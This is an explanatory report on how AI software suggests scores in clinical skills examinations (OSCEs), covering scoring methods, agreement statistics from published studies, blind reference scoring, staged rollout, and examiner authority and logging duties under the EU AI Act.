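# Human final authority over AI-suggested scores in clinical skills examinations, and the record of examiners' decisions

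## How clinical skills examinations are scored and where AI suggestions enter

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) tests whether candidates can carry out clinical work. Candidates move through a circuit of timed stations, each with a simulated clinical task, and examiners at the stations score them on a standard form. *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students' Characteristics Model on Reliability* traces the format to the medical educator Ronald Harden, who in 1975 sent students round 18 stations and two rest stations. Medical and nursing schools now use OSCEs widely, as do some bodies that license doctors.

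In some of these examinations, software analyses a recording of the station or a note the candidate wrote, picks out evidence and suggests a score. An examiner then accepts, modifies or rejects it. Those who favour this arrangement generally want the examiner to keep final authority, meaning the power and the practical ability to set the score that counts, whatever the software suggests. Whether an examiner has that practical ability depends a good deal on what is being scored and how marks determine the result.

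### One station, from the task to the result

In a station about a persistent cough, for example, the candidate reads a page of instructions and then meets a simulated patient, usually an actor, who follows the same script for every candidate. The candidate asks about the cough, perhaps listens to the chest, and explains what might be wrong, while an examiner watches and marks. PLAB 2 is the OSCE that the UK's General Medical Council runs for international medical graduates who want to work in the National Health Service. *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs* (Homer and Ababei, 2026) reports that a PLAB 2 station has three to five pages of instructions for the simulated patient and two to four pages of marking criteria.

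On a traditional form, the examiner fills in a checklist in which each item is one observable behaviour or criterion, such as "asks whether the cough comes at night". The medical school in *Standard setting made easy* gives two points for an item done completely, one for an item done partially and none for an item not demonstrated, and the sum is the station total. The examiner also gives a global rating, an overall judgement of the performance that is not calculated from the checklist. At that school it runs from 1 ("bad") through 2 ("need more efforts") to 5 ("excellent"). The examiner can use the global rating to reflect, for example, that a candidate asked every question on the list but in an order that made no clinical sense.

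Not every OSCE uses a checklist. PLAB 2 examiners score three broad domains from 0 to 4, for a station score out of 12, and also give a global grade from 0 to 3. Cope and Cullen note in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* that the station writers have dropped checklist-style marking altogether and instead use anchor statements, which are short descriptions of the performance that earns a given mark, at every other point on the scale. A program can search a transcript for a checklist item such as a question about night-time cough, but it is much less obvious what it should search for to tell a 3 from a 2 in a broad domain.

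The station still needs a cut score, the lowest score that passes. A common way to set it is borderline regression. For each station, staff plot every candidate's checklist total against the global rating that the same candidate received, and fit a straight line:

checklist total = a + b × global rating

The cut score is the total that the line predicts for a borderline performance. In the worked example in *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, borderline is a global rating of 2. The line predicts a total of 72 at that rating, so the station's cut score is 72. A line with a = 40 and b = 16 (values invented for illustration) would give this result, since 40 + 16 × 2 = 72. The cut score comes from the marks that examiners gave that group of candidates, not from a committee's decision in advance. This is the method's attraction, but it also means that anything that affects the marks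 can affect the standard.

The line also treats the step from fail to borderline as equal to the step from good to excellent. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* reasonably questions this, because the categories are ranked but nobody has measured the gaps between them.

Under the rule in *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, the overall pass mark for an examination is the sum of the station cut scores plus one standard error of measurement, a margin for the imprecision of the test. This margin is SD × √(1 − α), where SD is the standard deviation of candidates' scores and α is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the parts of the test rank the candidates. With α at 0.75, the margin is half a standard deviation. A candidate can do badly at one station under this rule and still pass, so a single wrong checklist item usually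 doesn't affect whether a candidate passes, though it can for those close to the pass mark.

An examination is high-stakes when its result decides whether a candidate moves up a year, graduates or gets a licence. A practice OSCE that ends in feedback is formative. A wrong score there may mislead a student, but it does not stop them from progressing or qualifying.

Developers test scoring software against human marks, which are themselves uneven. Homer and Ababei looked at PLAB 2 stations where two examiners had marked different candidates in parallel circuits. They fitted a regression line to each examiner's marks and measured the area between the two lines as a share of the whole plot, with 0 meaning identical scoring patterns. Across 8,238 pairings from 2016 to 2024, the median gap was 5.7%, and in the 5% of pairings with the largest gaps it was about 15% or more. Each examiner sees only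 about 32 candidates, so some of this must be chance. But the quality of the written guidance also seems to play a part. Eight of the ten stations with the largest average gaps had at some point used mark sheets that described only very good and very bad performances, compared with three of the ten with the smallest. An examiner who wants to reject a suggested score has the same need for guidance about the middle of the scale, since without it the examiner can only set their own opinion against the software's.

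### Where software can enter

The simplest use is transcription. Software turns the recorded speech into text and proposes no score, but every later step may depend on that text. The examiner has to judge whether the transcript is accurate and add what the words don't convey, such as where the candidate placed the stethoscope or how long the candidate waited after giving bad news.

The next step is evidence extraction, in which the software links an utterance, action or passage to a checklist item and gives its time or place in the source. An examiner can check in seconds whether a highlighted passage satisfies the item. But when the software has highlighted nothing, confirming that the candidate did not do something can mean going through the entire recording, unless the examiner was in the room and remembers.

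The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in the United States built a program named INCITE to score the notes that candidates wrote after seeing simulated patients in a licensing examination. Runyon, Harik and Barone (2022), in *"Cephalgia" or "migraine"?*, explain how INCITE looked for a finding such as "nocturnal cough". It searched for the exact phrase, then for near misspellings, then for other wordings that physicians had collected from earlier notes, such as "wakes up at night coughing". The developers tuned it to err towards missing findings that were present rather than crediting findings that were absent, which suited its purpose of picking out strong candidates safely. An examiner who used a program with the same tuning and checked only the passages it had highlighted would be reviewing the part of its work with the fewest mistakes, and could overlook findings it had missed.

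The software may also suggest a score for the item. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "assessment assistant" that offers time-stamped evidence and a suggested checklist mark. The rater verifies, edits or rejects the suggestion before settling the final score. The paper does not test this system, so it provides no evidence of how raters behave when they work this way. The examiner still has to judge both what the candidate did and whether it meets the standard. If the candidate asked about the cough at night but mumbled the question and ignored the answer, the examiner must decide whether that earns full credit, partial credit or none.

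Two well-known effects could distort the examiner's decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, as when an examiner hears the candidate ask a question but still accepts the AI's suggestion of "not done". Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to influence a later judgement, and it can occur whether the number comes from a program or from a colleague's pencilled mark.

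A suggested total is harder to judge than a suggested item, because an examiner can't tell whether "14 out of 20" is right just by looking at it. The examiner has to trace the total back to the items, which the software's design may or may not allow. INCITE's developers chose linear regression for the part of the note that recorded history and examination findings. Each expected finding added a fixed amount to the score, so two notes that differed by one finding differed in score by that amount. Runyon and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning might have predicted the physicians' scores more accurately, but would have made it impossible to say why two candidates got different marks. For an examiner with final authority, the possible gain in accuracy does not seem worth losing that explanation.

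The software can also flag marks that look wrong after an examiner has scored. This has the advantage that the examiner first judges without seeing a suggestion. Someone must then decide whether a flag is a good reason to change the mark. If the examiner and the software make the same error, no flag is raised. Ofqual (2026), the regulator of school examinations in England, calls AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking.

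Wherever software affects the marks, borderline regression compensates for an error that lowers every candidate's score equally but gives almost no protection against one that affects only a few. Suppose that, at the station with a cut score of 72, the software wrongly denies every candidate a four-point item and the examiners accept this. All totals and the regression line fall by four, so the cut score becomes 68 and nobody's result at the station changes. If the software instead misses the item only for candidates with a particular accent, who make up one in ten of the group and are spread evenly across the global ratings, the cut score falls by 0.4, to 71.6, while each of those candidates loses the full four points. A candidate with that accent who deserved 73 gets 69 and fails the station.

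That calculation assumes that examiners make their global ratings independently of the AI's suggestions. If an examiner reads the suggested marks before rating the performance, the rating may fall along with the checklist total, and the examination then loses the one judgement that could have shown something was wrong.

### How far practice has gone

AI has not yet gone far into the scoring of clinical skills examinations, at least in the published work on medical schools. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* (Thind, Javidi and Schwartz, 2026) reviews 39 studies from January 2022 to January 2026. Nineteen concerned virtual patients for student practice, and six concerned the scoring of OSCEs or simulations. All of the assessment work presented AI as support for faculty, not as a replacement. Most of that work was formative or exploratory,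 with little high-stakes use.

"Support" describes an intention here. Several of the assessment studies examined how closely AI scores agreed with human ones, which does not show what an examiner does with a suggestion on the screen. The review also excluded preprints and work not in English, and it covered undergraduate teaching, so it was unlikely to include licensing examinations.

No American or British licensing body appears to have announced an OSCE in which examiners accept, modify or reject suggested scores. The nearest case is Step 2 Clinical Skills of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, for which the NBME built INCITE. Candidates saw 12 simulated patients for 15 minutes each and had ten minutes after each encounter to write a note. Physicians were grading about 330,000 notes a year, and the developers hoped to spare them more than 150,000 of these notes. ECFMG (2019),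 which certifies international medical graduates for training in the United States, announced that computer-assisted scoring would begin that October. Where this scoring was used, physicians would also score notes that the computer placed below the 50th percentile, and the candidate would receive the average of the two scores.

This was machine scoring with a physician check on some notes, and nobody had final authority over the note score in the sense used here. If a note was in the upper half, the machine's score could stand without any physician reading it. If it was in the lower half, the final score was the average of the machine's and the physician's, so a 4 from the machine and a 6 from the physician gave the candidate a 5. The design sensibly put human effort where a wrong score was most likely to fail a candidate who should have passed or pass a weak one. But a physician who was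 certain that the machine's score was wrong could correct only half the error. The examination ended in 2021, so the arrangement had little time to build up a record.

C3DO, a newer American examination, may make greater use of AI. It is a multi-station OSCE from the National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners (NBOME), which sets licensing examinations for osteopathic physicians. NBOME (2026) presents it as one of two ways for students to meet the clinical skills requirement for a licence, beginning with the Class of 2029. Its description mentions osteopathic physician examiners and "innovative use of artificial intelligence", which could mean anything from transcription to scoring.

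Asia Business Daily's *Yonsei College of Medicine Develops AI for Medical Licensing Exam* describes CPX-MATE, a voice-based program that plays the patient and scores the student in real time. Of 43 students, 42 chose to use it to prepare for the practical part of South Korea's national licensing examination, but its scores do not count towards the result. PLAB 2 already has much of the equipment that AI-suggested scores would need. Examiners enter their marks on a digital platform, and invigilators can follow the marks and live video of the stations during the examination. Cope and Cullen describe this system in some detail but do not mention AI.

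## Choosing which scores the software may suggest

Before examiners see any suggestions, the team that runs the examination has to decide which scores the software may suggest. It makes sense to decide this separately for each checklist item. A program may be very good at detecting whether a candidate asked about a night-time cough but close to useless at judging whether the candidate avoided jargon, and a single accuracy figure for the whole station averages the two. For each item, the team can let the software suggest a score, let it show only extracted evidence, or not use it. Bad suggestions do harm even when examiners can reject them, because checking them takes time and examiners will miss some.

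A fair number of studies compare AI and human scores in clinical skills examinations. Most are small, and many tested models that developers have since replaced. They also report different statistics, which can give opposite impressions of the same program.

### What the agreement figures measure

Exact agreement, the share of scores on which the software and the human examiner coincide, is simple to understand but easily inflated. Suppose an examiner credits 90 of 100 candidates with washing their hands. A program that credits every candidate without analysing anything would agree with the examiner 90% of the time.

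Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them awards the credit:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that credits everybody has an exact agreement of 0.90 and a chance agreement of 0.90, so its kappa is 0. Suppose a second program credits 90 candidates, as the examiner did, but agrees with the examiner on 84 of those who washed their hands and four of the ten who did not. Its exact agreement is 0.88 and its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.33. The second program is more useful, though its exact agreement is lower.

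Kappa can also mislead, because a handful of disagreements can reduce it to zero when nearly every candidate earns full marks on an item. The raw counts are therefore worth requesting too, both of how often the software missed something the candidate did and of how often it credited something the candidate did not do.

For scores on a longer scale, most studies use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

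ICC = candidate variance / (candidate variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, give the usual bands for the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC): below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. This formula is for absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out the rater variance, so a program that marks every candidate exactly five points too low can still have an ICC of 1. A program with a high ICC may therefore still be harsh or lenient, so readers also need the average difference between the AI and human scores.

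### Written notes and reports

The clearest example of AI scores that agree well with human scores but are biased comes from Madrid. Luordo, Torres Arrese and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence as an Aid for the Correction*, had GPT-4 score the clinical reports that 96 students wrote during an OSCE. Two experts and an inexperienced grader also scored the reports, using a checklist the teaching team had designed. The ICC for a single rater was 0.77, which is good by the usual bands, but the AI's scores were 3.51 points lower on average. The paper also reports an ICC of 0.91, but that is for the average of several raters, so 0.77 is the relevant figure for an examiner who sees one suggestion on a screen.

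Borderline regression would offset much of a consistent harshness like this, but only if examiners all treat the suggestions the same way. If half of them raise the suggested scores and the other half accept them, a candidate's result depends on who was marking.

Software can closely match an examiner's average score and still change many students' grades. Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, gave ChatGPT-4 the scoring form and 127 notes that third-year students had written after an OSCE. One family physician had already graded the notes. Out of 28 points, the physician's mean was 23.13 and ChatGPT's was 24.11. Honours required 80%, or 22.4 points. The physician gave honours to 81 students, and ChatGPT gave honours to 118. The difference was this large because ChatGPT's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of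 1.27 against the physician's 2.84, and most of them were just above the honours threshold.

ChatGPT's scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the physician's scores in every part of the note. Thomas and colleagues conclude that it graded the history and physical examination sections reliably, but that doesn't seem to follow. The mean scores for physical examination were close, at 5.50 and 5.65 out of 7, but an examiner learns nothing about a particular note from a suggested 6 that reflects what most notes get. ChatGPT gave almost everyone full marks for the treatment plan. It credited vague tests such as a "panel for blood disorders", and it accepted myasthenia gravis as a diagnosis although the case included no signs of it.

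An older model did far better on the same type of material. Kubota and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Burke and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored 168 first-year students' notes on 85 elements. The model got 1% of the 14,280 scores wrong, while the simulated patients who scored the same notes got 7.2% wrong. The most likely explanation is the scoring form. GPT-3.5 scored 85 narrow elements per note, whereas ChatGPT-4 in the study by Thomas and colleagues scored four broad categories worth five to nine points each.

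A study of written coursework, rather than an OSCE, supports the same conclusion. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade, 2025) found that ChatGPT marked postgraduate answers 1.34 points lower than human graders did on a 10-point scale, and that over 60% of its grades fell outside the margin acceptable for high-stakes assessment. ChatGPT and the human graders disagreed less on checklist items than on items that called for evaluation or analysis.

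Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The effect of the form may well hold for longer, because it depends on how much judgement an item requires.

### Transcripts of the consultation

A transcript contains more than a note, but the qualities examiners score in a conversation are less definite. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 communication items, each scored from 1 to 5. The models scored ten recorded consultations, for which experts had agreed on a total of 174 item scores. Averaged over items and cases, the models matched the experts' score exactly 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point of it 67%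 to 87% of the time. They agreed with the experts on whether a performance was adequate, meaning a score of 3 or above, 75% to 88% of the time.

The lenient figures make the software seem more accurate than it is. On a five-point scale, a program that always gave a 4 would be within one point of every expert score of 3, 4 or 5. If most students are adequate, it would also usually be right about whether a student was adequate.

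The differences between items are more useful to an examination team. All four models did well at scoring whether the student clarified and verified information, assessed the patient's motivation and used encouragement. They all struggled to score whether the student acknowledged the illness's impact, minimised jargon and reached a shared plan. Nobody can score pacing or non-verbal behaviour from a plain transcript. The study had only ten consultations, so each item had at most ten expert scores. A model that is right eight times out of ten could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 45% and 97%. The results can therefore help the team choose which items to test properly, but there are too few to establish whether the models score any item well enough.

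There is much more data on one narrow question, whether the student summarised the patient's medical history. Geathers and colleagues cite earlier work at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, where GPT-4 judged this from the transcripts of 2,027 recorded OSCEs. Its kappa with human graders was 0.88.

Whether the software should suggest a score for an item depends largely on whether the transcript contains what the item assesses. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset* (shortened title), the same small model performed very differently from station to station.

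*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of human evaluators on 67 recorded dialogues. The ICC was 0.41 across all 14 stations and 0.85 at stations where the student only talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

Yokose and colleagues ran into the same problem in Japan. Their physicians scored 11 students from video and written notes, while ChatGPT-4, in January 2024, had only transcripts and notes. It still scored physical examination, which it could not see, and gave a higher score than the physicians did. Its median total was 30 out of 36 against the physicians' 24, and the ICC for the total was zero. Suggesting a score without evidence is more dangerous than suggesting none, so the team should switch off suggestions for items the software cannot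 observe.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in averages, but the evidence about individual candidates is still limited. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, 92 students each interviewed a voice-based virtual patient, and DeepSeek-V3 and ten faculty raters scored them out of 100. The medians were 93 and 94, but the ICC was only 0.51. The AI's score differed from the faculty score by 3.11 points on average, a sizeable difference given that the middle half of the faculty scores lay between 91 and 95.

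*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro with those of five instructors on seven interviews. On a scale of 0 to 125, the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences between AI and human scores, were −4.9 to 5.7 for GPT-o1 Pro and −8.6 to 11.7 for the newer GPT-5 Pro. The newer model may have done worse because the researchers gave it three or four transcripts at a time. The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It reports that GPT-o1 Pro scored 0.4 points above the instructors, but in its own table of means the model is 1.6 points below them. Seven interviews are too few for either figure to justify using the model in an examination.

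Zhang, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, reviewed 21 studies of AI-simulated patients and also found mixed results. In some comparisons, the AI scores agreed moderately to strongly with those of human raters, but in others they were inflated and inconsistent.

### Video and sensors

Software that analyses video of a procedure could in principle score what a transcript leaves out. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025) tested this at a Turkish state university with four skills, including basic life support and urinary catheterisation. According to AI MedEd Observatory, a university site that catalogues such studies, each skill had a sample of 43 to 58 students, and the models were ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, which are old by now. Two people scored the videos, and a third had scored the students live.

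Agreement was better on visible steps than on those that depend on hearing what the student said. One basic life support item asked whether the student had checked that the scene was safe, and saying so aloud was enough. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* reports that the three human raters gave averages of 0.94, 1.51 and 0.96 out of 2 points, while one model gave every student full marks. When trained raters differ this much, the team should rewrite the item before asking how well software scores it.

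For one skill, the human ratings averaged 10.44 and the AI ratings 16.07. For catheterisation, the totals were almost equal, at 27.02 and 26.68, but *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* reports kappa values around zero for several items. Some of this is because kappa can be low when nearly every student gets the same score, even if the raters mostly agree. For instance, nearly all students introduced themselves to the patient, and four of the five raters gave averages of 1.79 or more out of 2. Even so, similar totals don't show that the software recognised which students had completed which steps.

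Sensors can measure some things that a camera cannot. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared purpose-built systems with pairs of clinical experts at two student competitions in Nanjing. The intubation system used pressure, inductance and motion sensors. The cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) system combined sensors in the manikin with a camera that tracked the student's elbow angle. The history-taking system transcribed and scored a conversation with a virtual patient. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

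| Skill | Students | ICC, AI and experts | Average expert score minus AI score | Standard deviation of expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 24 | 0.40 | +8.23 | 7.78 |
| Intubation | 24 | 0.92 | −1.31 | 17.45 |
| CPR | 12 | 0.20 | +3.75 | 5.70 |

Wang and Wang read this as excellent agreement for intubation and poor agreement for CPR. However, an ICC depends on how much the candidates differ, and the students differed far more at intubation than at CPR. The paper's standard deviations and correlations imply that the gap between AI and expert scores had a standard deviation across students of about 9 points for history-taking, 9 for intubation and 6 for CPR. In points, the CPR system was therefore somewhat more consistent than the intubation system, which ranked the students well because their scores were so far apart. Near a pass mark, where candidates' scores are close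 together, a 9-point error is just as damaging whatever the ICC.

Wang and Wang also left out three students whose AI and expert scores differed by more than 30 points, after a panel of senior specialists reviewed their cases. Including these students did not change the main results. But large, rare errors are the ones an examiner with final authority would have to catch, so a team choosing items should study such cases first.

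A program can be repeatable without being accurate, because it may make the same mistake every time. The Nanjing systems gave identical scores when they rescored the data a day later, and GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent over five runs in the study by Geathers and colleagues. Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, asked models to rate photographs of stitches made by five trainee eye surgeons before and after a course. The models' ratings were repeatable but did not reflect the trainees' improvement.

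### Why the reference scores must be blind

All these figures compare the software's scores with human reference scores. If the people who gave the reference scores had already seen the software's suggestions, agreement partly measures how much they deferred to the software.

Suppose the software and an examiner working alone agree on 85% of items. The examiner then scores with the suggestions on the screen and accepts the software's score on half of the items where the two would have differed. Measured agreement rises to 92.5%, though the software is no more accurate. If the team uses the higher figure to justify showing more suggestions, it is treating examiners' deference as proof that the software was right.

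Several of the studies avoid this. The physician in the study by Thomas and colleagues graded the notes before ChatGPT did, and the experts in Nanjing did not know that anyone was comparing them with an AI system. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) has a design worth copying. Thirteen simulated patients scored the participants they had met, and four others scored the recordings independently and blind. The researchers compared these ratings only afterwards with scores that language models produced from the transcripts using the same scoring form.

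The largest deployment is at UT Southwestern, which has used software to score OSCEs since 2023. In *OASIS*, Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the current platform, which has processed more than 7,000 recordings and notes. They report a kappa of 0.830 between AI and human scores at one recent deployment, against 0.732 between human raters in the same setting, and credit both figures to a companion study of AI scoring of physical examinations by Kang and colleagues (2026). This deployment is harder to judge because *OASIS* does not say whether the human raters worked without seeing the AI's scores. Anyone who wants to rely on the 0.830 should first check this in the companion study.

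The question matters because the platform's normal procedure starts from the machine's score. Evaluators review it and then accept or override it, and they can accept many scores at once. Shakur and colleagues also report 93% to 96% item-level agreement with human graders across production cohorts. If any of those human scores began as accepted suggestions, the figure is too high as a measure of accuracy. They describe the agreement figures as "operational observations rather than controlled measurements".

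Even with blind raters, a higher kappa between the AI and a human than between two humans wouldn't show that the AI is the better examiner. Researchers who compare the software with a consensus of several people are using a steadier reference than any one person provides. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* found an average kappa of 0.39 between an AI examiner and clinicians and 0.33 between clinicians, but both figures are low and the "candidate" was itself an AI.

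A single reference rater is rarely enough. In the study by Takahashi and colleagues, the ICC was 0.38 for one instructor's score and 0.75 for the average of all five. If the physician in the study by Thomas and colleagues was no more reliable than one of those instructors, even a perfect scorer could have explained only about 38% of the variation in the physician's marks. ChatGPT's scores explained 10% or less, so an unreliable physician can't fully account for the weak result.

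The reference raters should also see and hear everything that counts towards the score, even if the software receives only a transcript. Yokose and colleagues suggest adding a group of humans who score from the transcript alone. This would show developers whether the software scores the transcript poorly or merely lacks the video, but the examiner would get a wrong suggestion in either case.

Human reference scores also contain factual errors, and *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o* argues for using AI as a second reader of CPR videos because people and the model make different errors. So when a blind rater and the software disagree, it makes sense for a second person to review the recording without knowing which score is the software's.

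### Introducing suggestions in stages

Software that suggests accurate scores in a research study may still fail in an examination hall with poor microphones and tired examiners. Kubota and colleagues propose testing for this gradually, in three phases.

In the practice phase, students use the system but the results have no consequences. Staff approve the prompts and scoring forms, try to provoke bad outputs, and review the failures on a fixed schedule.

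In the next phase, a mock OSCE, the team gives some stations AI assistance, runs others in the usual way, and compares examiner time, agreement between examiners and student workload. Examiners must check the extracted evidence, and the system records whether they accept, modify or reject each suggestion.

The team introduces the software in high-stakes examinations last, and only at stations where the anchor statements clearly describe observable behaviour and the software has already extracted evidence dependably under human supervision. Staff need a way to switch the system off during the examination and a person to whom they can refer problems, and candidates need a way to appeal. At each step, the team sets criteria in advance for reliability, validity, fairness between groups and workload, and moves on only when the station meets them.

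Kubota and colleagues call this proposal conceptual, and it has no trial results. They don't say what thresholds a station would have to meet. No one has shown that a system that passes a mock examination will behave the same way when careers depend on the result.

Their measure of agreement between examiners also needs care, because two examiners who see the same suggestion may agree more often simply by following it. A station could then meet the criterion for agreement because its examiners had relied on the software instead of judging separately. The mock examination would be a much better test if other raters scored a sample of recordings from both sets of stations blind. The team could then check whether examiners who had suggestions came closer to the blind scores than examiners who did not.

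The sample has to be large enough for each item. If a team checks 60 recordings and finds no errors on an item, the true error rate could still be about 5%. The team should count missed credits and undeserved credits separately, since a missed credit can fail a good candidate and an undeserved one can pass a weak candidate. It should also count both for each accent or language group with enough candidates, because errors confined to one group barely change the overall rate.

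A pass at this stage also stops being valid when the system changes. Shakur and colleagues point out that a company can change how its model behaves while keeping the same name, and that even a model on the institution's own computers can give different results after the surrounding software changes. After any such change, the team has to score the reference recordings again before examiners see the new suggestions.

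## Who is responsible for the score under law and examination rules

Even if the software suggests scores only for items on which it has tested well, some of its suggestions will be wrong, and someone has to be responsible for the results. Kubota and colleagues give the human assessor "final authority", which can mean that the assessor has the right to change a score, can realistically change it, or is held responsible for it afterwards. An institution can easily give an assessor one of these without the others.

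### The right, the ability and the accountability

The formal right to reject a suggested score is the easiest to provide, since it takes only a rule in the examination handbook and a "reject" button. The practical ability to do so is harder to provide, because an examiner needs time, access to the evidence, the clinical competence to judge it, and no penalty for disagreeing. An examiner with two minutes between candidates and 20 suggested item scores has six seconds for each, which is enough to read the item but not to replay the relevant part of the recording. If the department also ranks examiners by how often they agree with the software, they have good reason to accept its suggestions.

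Accountability means having to explain the result to the candidate, a regulator or a court, and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a human operator who had little control over it. A station examiner who is accountable for every score but has six seconds to check each one is in this position.

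No law sets out how to divide these powers within an OSCE. A reasonable division among the station examiner, the chief examiner who runs the marking, and the examination board that confirms the results would be:

| | Formal right | What the role needs in practice | Accountable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station examiner | Accept, modify or reject each suggestion | Time, the recording, clinical competence, no penalty for overrides | Giving an honest reason for each mark |
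| Chief examiner | Order a re-mark, switch off suggestions at a station | The decision log, spare examiners, authority to delay results | Examiner training and the conditions of marking |
| Examination board | Confirm, correct or annul results | Statistics for the whole cohort, independent advice on the software | The result, and the decision to use the software |

The board should be accountable for the result because it alone chose the software and sees all the candidates. A station examiner can't tell from one room that the software is missing answers given in a particular accent.

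### Oversight and logs under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. For an OSCE, the provider will usually be a software company and the deployer a medical school, though a school that builds its own system is both. An American company that sells scoring software to a school in Madrid is also a provider under the Act, because Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

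Point 3(b) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses tests counting towards a final evaluation and proposes grades. A program that suggests OSCE scores closely matches this example. Point 3(b) does not cover a practice OSCE that produces only feedback, unless teachers use the feedback reports to decide end-of-year grades.

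The European Commission says in the draft that an examiner's review does not take a product out of the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also be the reason a system is not high-risk.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, covers the design of that oversight. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations for humans to decide on.

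Awareness is a rather weak requirement. A provider could arguably meet it with a warning on the login page, and evidence is needed to show whether such warnings change what raters do. Article 26 comes closer to requiring practical ability, since the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time per candidate. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check a suggestion, but no court appears to have decided this for an examination.

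These duties apply to the company and the school. An examiner working under the school's authority is not a deployer, so the school cannot meet its duty by stating in the examiners' contract that they are responsible for the software's mistakes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. However, data protection law prohibits institutions from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

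The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is short for an examination. Suppose a candidate fails an OSCE in June, fails the resit the following May and then has to leave the course. A school that kept its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted the June log in December, before anyone knew how much the June result would matter. A school that uses a hosted service also needs a contract that gives it the logs, since otherwise the company controls them and may delete them on its own schedule.

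Article 12 doesn't expressly require an AI system used in education to record whether the examiner accepted, modified or rejected each suggestion. It requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification systems. A school could therefore have a log that meets the Act's minimum and still be unable to show who decided a score.

The Act also bans providers from supplying, and institutions from using, systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the ban began on 2 February 2025 and carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It matters for OSCEs because many forms include an item on empathy. The European Commission counts emotions inferred from facial expressions, posture or movement as based on biometric data,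 but not emotions inferred from typed text. Software that looks for an empathic phrase in a transcript therefore seems to be outside the ban. Software that judges from a candidate's face or voice whether they felt compassion is probably banned, and an examiner's power to reject the suggestion would not make it lawful. The medical exception is for uses such as treatment, so it does not obviously cover testing a medical skill.

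### Tools that check scores after the examiner

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. A system can qualify if it is intended only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in human decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review;
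- prepare for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work.

A program that suggests scores meets none of the four conditions. The European Commission does not regard attributing a score as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation about a case as preparation. Plain transcription probably qualifies, because it only changes the format of the data. But if the school buys transcription and scoring as a single product, the draft treats them as one system, which makes the transcription high-risk too.

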